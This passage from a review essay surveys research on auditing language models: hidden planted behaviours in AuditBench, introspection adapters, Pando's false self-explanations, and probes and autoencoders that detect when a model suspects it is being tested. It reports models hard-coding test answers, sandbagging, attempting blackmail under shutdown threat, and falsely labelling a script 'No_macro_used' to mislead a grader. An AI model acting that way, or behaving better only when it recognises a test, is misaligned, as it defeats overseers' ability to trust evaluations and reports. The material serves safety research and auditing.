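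Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built such a collection in *AuditBench*. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular circumstances. One version subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

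The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained one version of the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and another on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using a milder and a stronger method. The milder method used conversations in which a language model had rewritten confessions to remove the admission. The stronger method also used the original confessions, as examples of what not to write. Combining the 14 behaviours with two planting methods and two suppression methods produced 56 models.

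An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model. In every run it could set system prompts and converse with the model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, for 896 runs per tool. Ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones is a generous standard, and the collection includes no harmless models, so the results measure how often the agent finds a flaw but not how often it would report one that doesn't exist.

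The most successful tools were black-box. Prefilling lets the agent write the opening words of the model's answer. User sampling has the model write the user's side of the conversation, as in the 2025 auditing game. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without chat formatting. Each had a plain version and a "scaffolded" one, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returns all the results.

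| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Plain versions of these three | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five white-box tools: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. For models with the milder training against confession, the tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average if the models were trained on documents, but changed it by less than a percentage point if they were trained on conversations. For models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 points on those trained on documents and 3.8 points on those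 trained on conversations.

White-box tools helped in individual cases. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. An activation oracle raised the figure to 14, but scaffolded prefilling and text completion each raised it to 15. This model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to tune their tools. No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user sampling succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic when it wrote as the user.

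### Good evidence and a confused agent

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool can produce output that points to the hidden behaviour but the agent using it does no better. One cause is that agents don't make good use of their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it, and agents with prefilling often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding removes this problem by operating the tools for them, which explains why the same technique could score 35 percent in one form and 58 percent in another.

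A tool can also distract the agent from questions that would have worked. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of those runs they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering did more damage, because steered models often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained for and the agent then investigated the false confession.

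Agents could have relevant evidence and still fail to form the right hypothesis. One model, when given an impossible programming problem, wrote code that produced the expected answers to the tests and presented it as a full solution. The sparse autoencoder returned features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The connection is obvious to someone who already knows the secret, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. Agents also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but agents mistook this for sycophancy.

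The comparison favoured the scaffolded tools in one respect, because an agent could give them a hint about what to look for and they would write new prompts based on it. The autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle returned readings from the same 50 generic prompts every time, and the oracle always received the same question. An agent that suspected something about AI policy could not request activations from a conversation on that subject. AuditBench therefore gives little evidence of how much an internal tool would help an investigator who could choose the prompts.

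If agents struggle to form the right hypothesis, another option is to get it from the model under investigation. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, each with a different known behaviour, and then trained one small set of extra weights that made any of these copies describe its own behaviour when asked. These weights can also be attached to a new model derived from the same original. The method counts as white-box because it changes the model's weights, but the auditor reads only the model's answers.

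With the adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool and 44 percent for the best tool that used activations. The 53 and 44 percent figures don't match the current AuditBench results. This is probably because Sheshadri and colleagues later found an error in the data for the stronger training against confession, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. When Shenoy and colleagues attached an adapter to a copy of the model that tries to please its grader, it disclosed 16 of its 52 biases instead of 2, but never mentioned the aim behind them. The adapters produced claims of sandbagging in 33 percent of answers from the two sandbagging models in AISI's game, but also in about 16 percent of answers from AuditBench models that didn't sandbag.

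*WaXup* (2026) improves the training by merging two of the fine-tuned copies to create extra examples, with descriptions that cover both behaviours. On smaller AuditBench models, adapters trained this way kept improving after the baseline had peaked.

### When the model's own explanation is wrong

If a model explains its behaviour accurately, an auditor can just ask it, and any white-box tool will seem to add little. The tool might still be valuable when the explanation is false. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this by controlling the explanations a model gives of its own behaviour.

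Researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each input has ten labelled fields, and each rule uses between one and four of them. For example, a model might break a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk estimate is above 70. A third of the models learned to give the true rule as their reason. Another third learned to cite a false rule based on entirely different fields, such as whether the user was authorised. The rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

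Every auditor saw the same ten decisions by a model and at most one kind of extra information. One language model used these to infer the rule behind the decisions, and another applied the inferred rule to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage of the model's decisions on those inputs that each auditor predicted correctly.

| Extra information | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
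|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model's explanations were true, asking for one worked at least as well as any white-box method. When they were false, asking did slightly worse than looking at the ten decisions alone, and two white-box methods did 3 to 4 points better. The other three white-box methods made no reliable difference in any column.

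The two that helped both measure influence. Let Δ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". The gradient method calculates how much Δ would change if the numbers representing one field changed slightly:

influence of a field = size of ∂Δ / ∂(embedding of that field)

If a small change to "logging" moves Δ a lot but a small change to "user authorisation" hardly does, logging is probably part of the rule. Relevance patching refines this calculation by changing how influence passes back through the layers.

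Zhong and colleagues then examined why each method's scores varied in one of their scenarios, a decision about buying a car. For relevance patching, whether a field was in the rule accounted for about 56 percent of the variation, and which field it was accounted for 3 percent. For the logit lens, the figures were 2 and 47 percent. The logit lens was detecting, for example, that the input mentioned a car's colour, whether or not colour affected the decision. In this test, the useful tools were those that could distinguish information the model used from information that was merely present.

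Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information that the tool's output provides about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor could get from the observed decisions and the explanation. It is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If I is 0.02, the gain can't be more than 10 percentage points. If the explanation completely reveals the rule, I is zero and no tool can add anything.

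These gains call for caution for two reasons. First, the auditors with internal tools never saw the model's explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tools and a true explanation together would beat a true explanation alone. Second, a simple program with no access to the internals scored 78.5 percent on the models with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching. It used the fact that the rules were decision trees, listing trees consistent with the ten decisions and taking a vote. A real auditor wouldn't know the form of the rule in advance, but the result suggests that better analysis of behaviour could replace some of what the internal tools supplied. The tools were most useful when data was scarce. With only three observed decisions, relevance patching added about 10 points where the explanation was missing or false.

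### Predicting the effect of a different prompt

Both of these tests used flaws that researchers had planted, but Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for strange behaviour that nobody had planted in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They ran models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and collected 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find its cause.

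In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11 when called with 10 and 2, but Gemma described the range as if 10 were the upper limit in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses, which showed that the original names had caused the mistake.

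Experiments like this provide questions with known answers. A second model reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. An edit counts as having an effect if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it moved it by at most 15. The predictor can work from the conversation alone or make up to five calls to an internal tool. These are the AUROC scores on 1,294 questions about Gemma:

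| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. It also held when the number of tool calls changed and after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings. These predictors are much more capable than the Haiku agent in AuditBench, so a weak investigator can't fully explain the disappointing results there.

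The predictors did use the tools' output, which helped them in some cases and misled them in others. In one conversation, the user asked for a small model to run a chatbot, and Gemma recommended one that can't generate text. The NLA's descriptions contained no sign of the distinction between models that can generate text and models that can't, and the predictor correctly concluded that reminding Gemma what a chatbot does would not help. In another conversation, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned, having copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. xQc is a famous streamer, and because the NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, it had leaned towards the right answer.

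The predictor needed a causal statement, that this part of the prompt produced that behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues searched the NLA descriptions in 479 cases where the edit did matter, and found such a statement in 3 of them. Vaguer hints were common, but adding them to the predictions made from the conversation raised the AUROC by 0.001. Like the logit lens in Pando, the tools mostly show what is present rather than what causes the behaviour.

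Defenders of such tools often say that they suggest hypotheses, which other methods can then test. To see how often this help is needed, the researchers described four behaviours from the NLA paper to two older Claude models without giving the causes. Both models usually included the right cause among their first three guesses. For the case where Claude reported 491 instead of 492, the first guess was right in all 20 attempts. An auditor may need less help thinking of explanations than choosing between them. This applies to behaviour that someone has already noticed, not to a search for unknown flaws.

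The test can't show that internal tools are useless for explaining behaviour. It excluded steering and activation patching, because using either would be close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result, and it didn't include attribution graphs or the J-lens. Every behaviour in the test also had a cause that someone could find by editing the prompt, so a predictor could usually see the cause by reading the conversation. Internal tools are more useful to auditors when editing the prompt wouldn't reveal the cause.

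Questioning the model about itself also had limits. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, and its predictions improved a great deal. But Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same examples, predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well, and the reverse was also true. The models seem to have learned only what an outside observer could, with no sign of special access to their own workings.

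### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason why the same tools had done well in auditing games. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour makes related concepts appear in its activations even where they are irrelevant. A model trained to keep a secret word may represent that word at the start of every answer, so an auditor only has to look for a concept that nothing in the prompt explains. In natural cases, an ordinary part of the prompt usually causes the behaviour, so no concept stands out as unexplained.

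Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method affects how easily tools find a planted quirk. They trained versions of two small open models, each with about a billion weights, to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk by seven methods and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. Any difference in how easily a tool found the quirk would therefore have to come from something other than the quirk's strength.

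Most of the methods add the quirk after a model's ordinary training. The most realistic method instead alters some of the data in a normal stage of training, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers made another 96 models by distillation, in which a fresh model learns only from the answers of a model that already has the quirk.

An activation oracle, given the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, identified the quirk 41 percent of the time in directly trained models, 16 percent in distilled models and 11 percent in models trained by the most realistic method. Scores were generally low for that method, but there was otherwise no consistent ranking of the training methods. A method that made one quirk easy to read could make another hard to read, and rankings changed between the two original models. Earlier work by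 Minder and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data makes quirks harder to detect. In eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, mixing substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy twice, raised it twice and hardly changed it four times.

Tests on planted flaws may therefore overstate how well internal tools work, but they can also understate it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that planting a behaviour often damages the rest of the model. The released Pando models that had no training in explaining themselves scored 14 percent below the original Gemma on a test of conversation. Some gave no reason when asked for one, because they had learned to write a single word. After Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them more gently, the logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Among 19 of the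 Lottery models, those that had kept more general knowledge tended to have quirks that were easier to read with the logit lens (a rank correlation of 0.76). Internal tools may therefore fail on some models because planting the behaviour damaged them.

Neither paper tested natural flaws in leading models. Szablewski and colleagues used harmless quirks in very small models, and Wang and colleagues found only a correlation between damage and readability. Still, their results mean that a tool's score on one kind of planted flaw can't be assumed to hold for another kind, let alone for a flaw that arose by accident.

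### Weak tools or leaky models

One interpretation of these experiments is that current internal tools are not very good. They show which concepts are active, but an auditor needs to know which ones affect the model's choices, and a few well-designed prompts will usually reveal more. The other interpretation is that the experiments favour questioning because the researchers trained the flaw into the model using words it could easily be led to repeat.

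There is good evidence of leaks. Scaffolded text completion, the best tool in AuditBench, succeeded in 87 and 83 percent of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall score of 58 percent implies a rate of only about 31 percent on models trained on conversations. A model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4's odd behaviour will tend to write another one when given raw text to continue. No developer would expect the training data to describe an accidental flaw.

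Wang and colleagues trained a set of medical models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, to favour certain answers depending on the patient, for instance to prefer lower doses for Asian patients. The training covered only the answers, but the bias still appeared in many of the models' reasoning. The more often it appeared there, the better an auditor tended to do without internal tools (a correlation of 0.79). Adding any one of the three available internal tools improved the auditor's results on the racial bias, but honesty steering worsened them on a bias about age.

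Leaks can't fully explain questioning's advantage, though, because they should help internal tools as well. In AuditBench, the internal tools made their only real gains on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, which were also the easiest models to question. On the 14 hardest models, trained on conversations and with the stronger training, questioning lost its advantage, but the internal tools didn't gain a clear one. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. This may be partly because the researchers had tuned their tools only on models with the milder training. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, there were no planted flaws to leak, and the internal tools still added nothing.

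The first reading therefore explains more of the evidence about current tools, while the second explains why questioning has seemed so effective. An auditor with limited time would do best to start with many varied prompts. Among internal methods, there is so far more reason to trust those that measure influence than those that list contents, though the direct evidence for this comes from one small model with artificial rules.

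None of these studies reproduces a capable model concealing a flaw that it acquired through ordinary training, which is where internal tools should matter most. Researchers could get closer by planting flaws during normal training or through distillation and checking that the models still work properly. The agent would also need to be able to use its tools on any conversation it chose.

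## Detecting when a model suspects it is being tested

Even skilful questioning only shows how a model behaves under questioning. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will overstate its safety. Suppose a model never helps with a certain crime when it recognises a test, and helps 5 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 90 percent of tests and mistakes 1 percent of real conversations for tests, auditors will measure a rate of 0.5 percent, while the rate in real use will be about 5 percent.

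The simplest check is to count how often the model says in its reasoning or answers that it might be in a test. A high count is evidence that the model suspects a test. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic explains why it withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a financial crime. The model often said it was in a test, and because the scenarios were all variants of three stories, Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised the ones where it didn't say so.

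A low count shows much less, because the model may have suspected a test without mentioning it. Newer models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so the count could fall even as models recognize tests more often.

### The first probes and the Sonnet 4.5 assessment

In 2025, researchers began using probes to look for signs that a model recognizes a test without saying so. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) averaged a model's activations on text about testing and on text about ordinary deployment, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. The researchers computed a direction for each of six datasets at each of 80 layers, 480 in total, and kept the best one for each dataset. Because tests and ordinary chats differ in superficial ways, they compared these probes with classifiers that used only prompt length or special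 tokens, and with random directions at the same layer.

Later studies covered more models and gave mixed results on whether awareness increases with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* examined 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights and found that awareness, as measured by probes, rose steadily with size. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 35 models, and its highest AUROC, 0.86, came from a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Even a small model's activations will differ between an exam question and a chat, whether or not the model draws any conclusion from the difference.

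Steering experiments provided some evidence that models use this information. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering along a test-awareness direction affected whether models complied with harmful requests. The study of 35 models found that only strong steering across several layers changed behaviour.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, made the problem much more visible. Fortune (2025) reported that the model had told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." According to a summary by Tim Hua, who was working on a similar project, Anthropic found that evaluation-related sparse-autoencoder features became more active later in training. Steering against these features made the model mention tests less often and sometimes made it misbehave more often. In *Eval Awareness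 is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker thought this was the result to expect if the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test, but said it was still unclear whether that was the cause.

### Fifty tokens from each transcript

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimated how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to describe the activation at each one. A language model then graded whether each description mentioned a test or only described an exam-like task. For a chemistry question from the benchmark GPQA, "GPQA-style question" counted as awareness but "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on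 97 percent of them. This shows that the grader classified the descriptions much as people do, but the descriptions themselves could still be wrong.

A transcript counted as showing test awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions did. By this measure, more than 5 percent of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. It mentioned one in more than 5 percent of transcripts on only one evaluation, which involved blackmail.

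For comparison, the researchers applied the method to transcripts from ordinary use. It flagged 2 of 50 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4 percent as a rough noise level. With only 50 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be from under 1 percent to about 14 percent, so a reading just above 5 percent is weak evidence of anything unusual. Rates were also low in conversations with users, including a set flagged for harmful content or attempted jailbreaks, which is a harder comparison because such conversations can look like safety tests.

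Some of what the method detected was probably harmless. On SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming problems, the descriptions sometimes named the benchmark, but a model can recognise a benchmark without suspecting that anyone is testing its honesty.

### Changing how much a prompt looks like a test

Nobody can check directly what Opus 4.6 believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should have made it more or less likely to suspect a test. In one experiment, they steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test, using the difference between its activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a matching prompt that didn't. In another, they had Claude rewrite evaluation prompts to look more like real use. For example, a multiple-choice question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made it in a lab and wanted to know which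 of four compounds it was, with the same spectrum to interpret.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* repeated the experiments in July with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), using a much simpler score:

score = average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" − average log-probability of 100 unrelated words

| Experiment | NLA | J-lens |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on six evaluations | Moved as expected on all six | Moved as expected on all six |
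| Realistic rewrites of eleven evaluations | Equal or lower on all eleven, several within noise | Lower on all eleven, statistically significant on eight |
| Sixteen evaluations compared with ordinary use | Above 5 percent on ten | Above Claude Code on twelve, above Claude.ai chats on ten |

The rewriting experiment is more persuasive than the steering experiment because it changed only the text. Steering adds a "test" direction to the activations, so a tool that reads activations would very likely detect it.

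The two methods also tended to agree. In a sample of points where the model was about to respond during an audit, a point the NLA had flagged had a higher J-lens score than an unflagged one about 85 percent of the time. But the NLA had flagged only 198 of roughly 94,000 such points. Because flagged points were so rare, an alarm based on the lens score alone would probably go off mostly at points the NLA had not flagged.

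### Why a reading of 20 percent is not a degree of belief

The NLA method's reading depends on how many tokens the researchers sampled. Suppose one description in 1,000 mentions a test by accident, independently of the others. With 50 tokens per transcript, the method would flag about 5 percent of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). With 200 tokens, it would flag about 18 percent of the same model's transcripts. A reading of 20 percent therefore doesn't mean that the model thought there was a 20 percent chance of a test, or that it recognised one test in five.

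The method can also underestimate how often a model suspects a test. In the blackmail evaluation, the model mentioned a test more often than the NLA detected awareness of one. This was partly because the remarks took up only a small part of responses thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 tokens could easily miss them. More troublingly, even the descriptions of tokens right beside such a remark did not mention a test, which more sampling would not fix.

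Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the readings only for comparisons. If rewriting an evaluation lowers its reading from 20 to 10 percent, the rewrite has probably made the prompt more convincing. Comparisons could still mislead if one version produced much longer responses, because 50 tokens would then cover a smaller share of the text.

Figures from different safety reports are even harder to compare because the reports may count different units. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic counted individual turns in its automated audits, excluding scenarios that mentioned testing. About 7.6 percent of turns showed awareness of being tested, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4 percent were ambiguous. In ordinary Claude Code use, about 0.3 percent of turns showed awareness, or 7 of roughly 2,700. The 43 percent Anthropic reported for the later Mythos 5.2 is a share of whole transcripts.

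The difference doesn't show that awareness rose nearly sixfold. If each turn had an independent 7.6 percent chance of showing awareness, 55 percent of ten-turn transcripts would contain at least one such turn. The smaller rise from three other earlier models to Mythos 5.2 is more meaningful because those figures use the same scale. Still, cheema argues that confusing wording and incomplete results leave the extent of Mythos 5.2's awareness unclear.

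Internal methods can also disagree. Anthropic built a probe for Mythos Preview from prompts that presented a situation as a test and prompts that didn't. The probe was noisy, and its scores correlated only weakly with judgments based on descriptions of the activations. Anthropic had more confidence in the cases both methods flagged, which is sensible, but the weak correlation makes it hard to trust a rate from either method alone.

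### Suppressing the idea of a test

*Verbalizable Representations* tested whether this awareness affects behaviour by suppressing it in Sonnet 4.5. In the test scenario, the model manages a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. As the model read the emails, the J-lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

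The researchers deleted the directions for 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and "benchmark", from the layers where the lens works best. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71 percent to 3 percent. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13 of 180, or 7 percent. In most of the other runs, the model still declined, often because it considered blackmail wrong whatever its situation.

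The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the only comparison was with the unaltered model. Deleting 28 unrelated words would have shown whether disrupting the model's reasoning was enough to cause some blackmail. The paper reports such controls for other experiments but not for this one.

Anthropic did include such a control when it tested an early version of Mythos Preview. It suppressed, in turn, three directions derived from prompts about an agent that recognises a test, an agent whose outputs someone is monitoring, and an agent that behaves differently when observed. For comparison, it suppressed directions derived from pairs of irrelevant sentences, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station." The steering was about as strong as it could be without producing strange output.

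Suppressing any of the three made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased its average score for misaligned behaviour. Cooperation with users who wanted help with something harmful rose most. Deception and obedience to harmful system prompts rose less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Self-preservation and power-seeking changed little. The irrelevant directions had small or statistically insignificant effects, so steering by itself doesn't explain the results. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than unaltered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

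In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi reports that Anthropic had found the same pattern in Opus 4.6. thezvi adds that steering made the model mention tests less often but, at least on some measures, had little effect on unspoken awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later re-examined transcripts from that audit. They found almost no awareness to suppress on six of nine evaluations, while on the other three, unspoken awareness fell as the steering became stronger.

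Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2 offers little or no comparable estimate, as cheema objected.

### What the increase in misconduct means

The worrying interpretation is that the model behaves well in tests partly because it recognises them, and would behave worse in real use. But suppressing that recognition might also remove caution that the model would have in real use. Anthropic raised both possibilities for Opus 4.6, and suggested that the model might recognise misuse partly by considering whether it is in a test. Thezvi remarks that this shouldn't be very difficult to check.

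The second possibility is plausible. The words deleted from Sonnet 4.5 included "sham" and "faker" as well as "benchmark", and an assistant reading real email needs the concept of fakery to spot a forged invoice. In one of Anthropic's audits, Mythos Preview refused to help buy weapons-grade uranium, and a description of its activations read "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation", which combines suspicion of a test with suspicion of the user. If the activations combine the two in a similar way, suppressing one could easily weaken the other.

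To check whether suppressing a model's awareness of being tested also removes anything else, researchers could suppress it while the model handles harmful requests from real users. If the model complied more often even where readings of its internal representations had shown no suspicion of a test, the suppression must have removed something else. They could also check whether the altered model was worse at recognising genuine scams.

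How strongly researchers suppress the model's awareness of being tested also matters. On the J-lens scale for Opus 4.6, ordinary conversations scored about 1, and the evaluations that looked most like tests scored two or three points higher. To imitate real use, researchers would want to lower those scores to about 1. Suppressing awareness as strongly as the model can tolerate might push the scores well below 1, making the model more trusting than the one users encounter.

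There may also be more than one kind of evaluation awareness. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separated cases where the open model Qwen3-32B wrote that a user was testing its ability to follow instructions from cases where it wrote that the user was testing its limits. In every steering condition, the model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the instruction-following cases. Suppressing awareness in general could therefore make a model more or less compliant, depending on which kind of test it suspected.

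To confirm that suppressing evaluation awareness reproduces a model's real behaviour, researchers need a model whose real behaviour they already know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes one that was trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering against evaluation awareness made it write code as it would in deployment, which is good evidence that the technique can work. But type hints have nothing to do with caution, so the experiment can't show whether suppression would also weaken a model's ability to recognise misuse.

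Some models may behave worse when they suspect a test. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a review of activations found cases where the model seemed to think its environment was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. In others, it seemed to think that someone was testing whether it would refuse, and it complied. There were also cases where it seemed to suspect a test without saying so and behaved well. Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts as concerning, and all the activations came from an early version of the model, so these cases don't show how common each pattern is. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* cites further work on this possibility, including Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*.

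Tests could make such a model look worse than it would be in conversations that it recognises as real. The greater danger would be that the model mistakes a real system for a simulation and does real damage. Anthropic's audits now measure how often a model takes seriously harmful actions after concluding that its situation isn't real.

### Asking afterwards and building better tests

Auditors could avoid using activations by asking the model after a test whether the transcript came from an evaluation. This takes little effort, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two problems with it. The question prompts the model to look back over the whole conversation and combine clues it hadn't put together at the time. The model might also lie.

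They suggest that an NLA is less vulnerable to both problems because it describes a single activation and is trained to capture what that activation contains. This is plausible, but they present it as speculation, and an NLA can add its own inferences. They also don't report directly comparing NLA readings with the model's answers to such a question.

A follow-up question is still useful for checking how realistic a test is. If the model can't recognize the evaluation even when it reviews the whole transcript, it is less likely to have recognized it during the test. Auditors could also ask a different model, which would have less reason to lie. Its answer would show how artificial the transcript looks, but not what the first model had noticed.

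More realistic tests deal with the cause of the problem, and internal readings can help auditors decide which tests to improve. The rewrites for Opus 4.6 reduced the model's awareness of being tested but didn't eliminate it. They changed only the user's messages, because many of the system prompts described tools that the tests needed. Some clues may have remained in the system prompts. Rewording also can't solve the problem Anthropic had with Haiku 4.5, where a model that recognised one story could probably recognise dozens of variants.

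Rewritten tests also provide a way to estimate the effect of awareness without altering the model:

effect of making the test realistic = misconduct in the realistic version − misconduct in the original

If internal readings show that the rewrite reduced awareness and misconduct stays the same, the original results are easier to trust. If misconduct rises, awareness may have been restraining the model, although the rewrite might also have made a harmful request more persuasive. Suppression leaves the request alone but changes the model, which could damage it. Running both experiments on the same evaluations would therefore be more informative than repeating either one. If misconduct rose by a similar amount in both, neither damage to the model nor a more persuasive request would easily explain it.

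## Explaining incidents, and who is allowed to look inside

Even good tests miss some misbehaviour, and when it turns up, a developer has to find the cause before fixing it. Unlike an auditor, who may not know what to look for, an investigator has a transcript that shows what the model did wrong. Readings of the model's activations can then suggest why. They are most valuable when someone can confirm the suggested cause by other means.

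### English prompts, Russian replies

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. One of these prompts mentioned vodka and got a reply in Russian. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, although anyone with only the original transcript would probably have blamed "vodka".

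The researchers had also run an NLA on the transcript, and its descriptions mentioned Russian at tokens before "vodka", so something else must have prompted the idea. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was a native Russian speaker. The researchers then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions of five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. Mentions of the reply's language appeared well before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA was not just adding languages at random.

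Because the idea was so persistent and had so little basis in the prompts, the researchers suspected faulty training data, perhaps foreign-language examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose responses had not. Training on such pairs would teach a model to look for faint signs of the user's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

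That last step makes this one of the best examples of an internal reading leading to a cause, since anyone with access to the data can see an English prompt paired with a Russian response. It is less clear how much the NLA was needed. A developer whose model answers English prompts in Russian might search for mismatched pairs anyway, and Karvonen and colleagues found that language models could usually guess the causes of behaviours described in the same NLA paper. Finding the pairs also doesn't prove they were the whole cause. A stronger test would be to remove them, retrain the model and see whether it stopped switching languages.

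### A false label in a script

The second case comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a task without macros but used one anyway, and it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. The NLA described the variable as a trick to mislead a presumed grader, though the model's written output never mentioned a grader.

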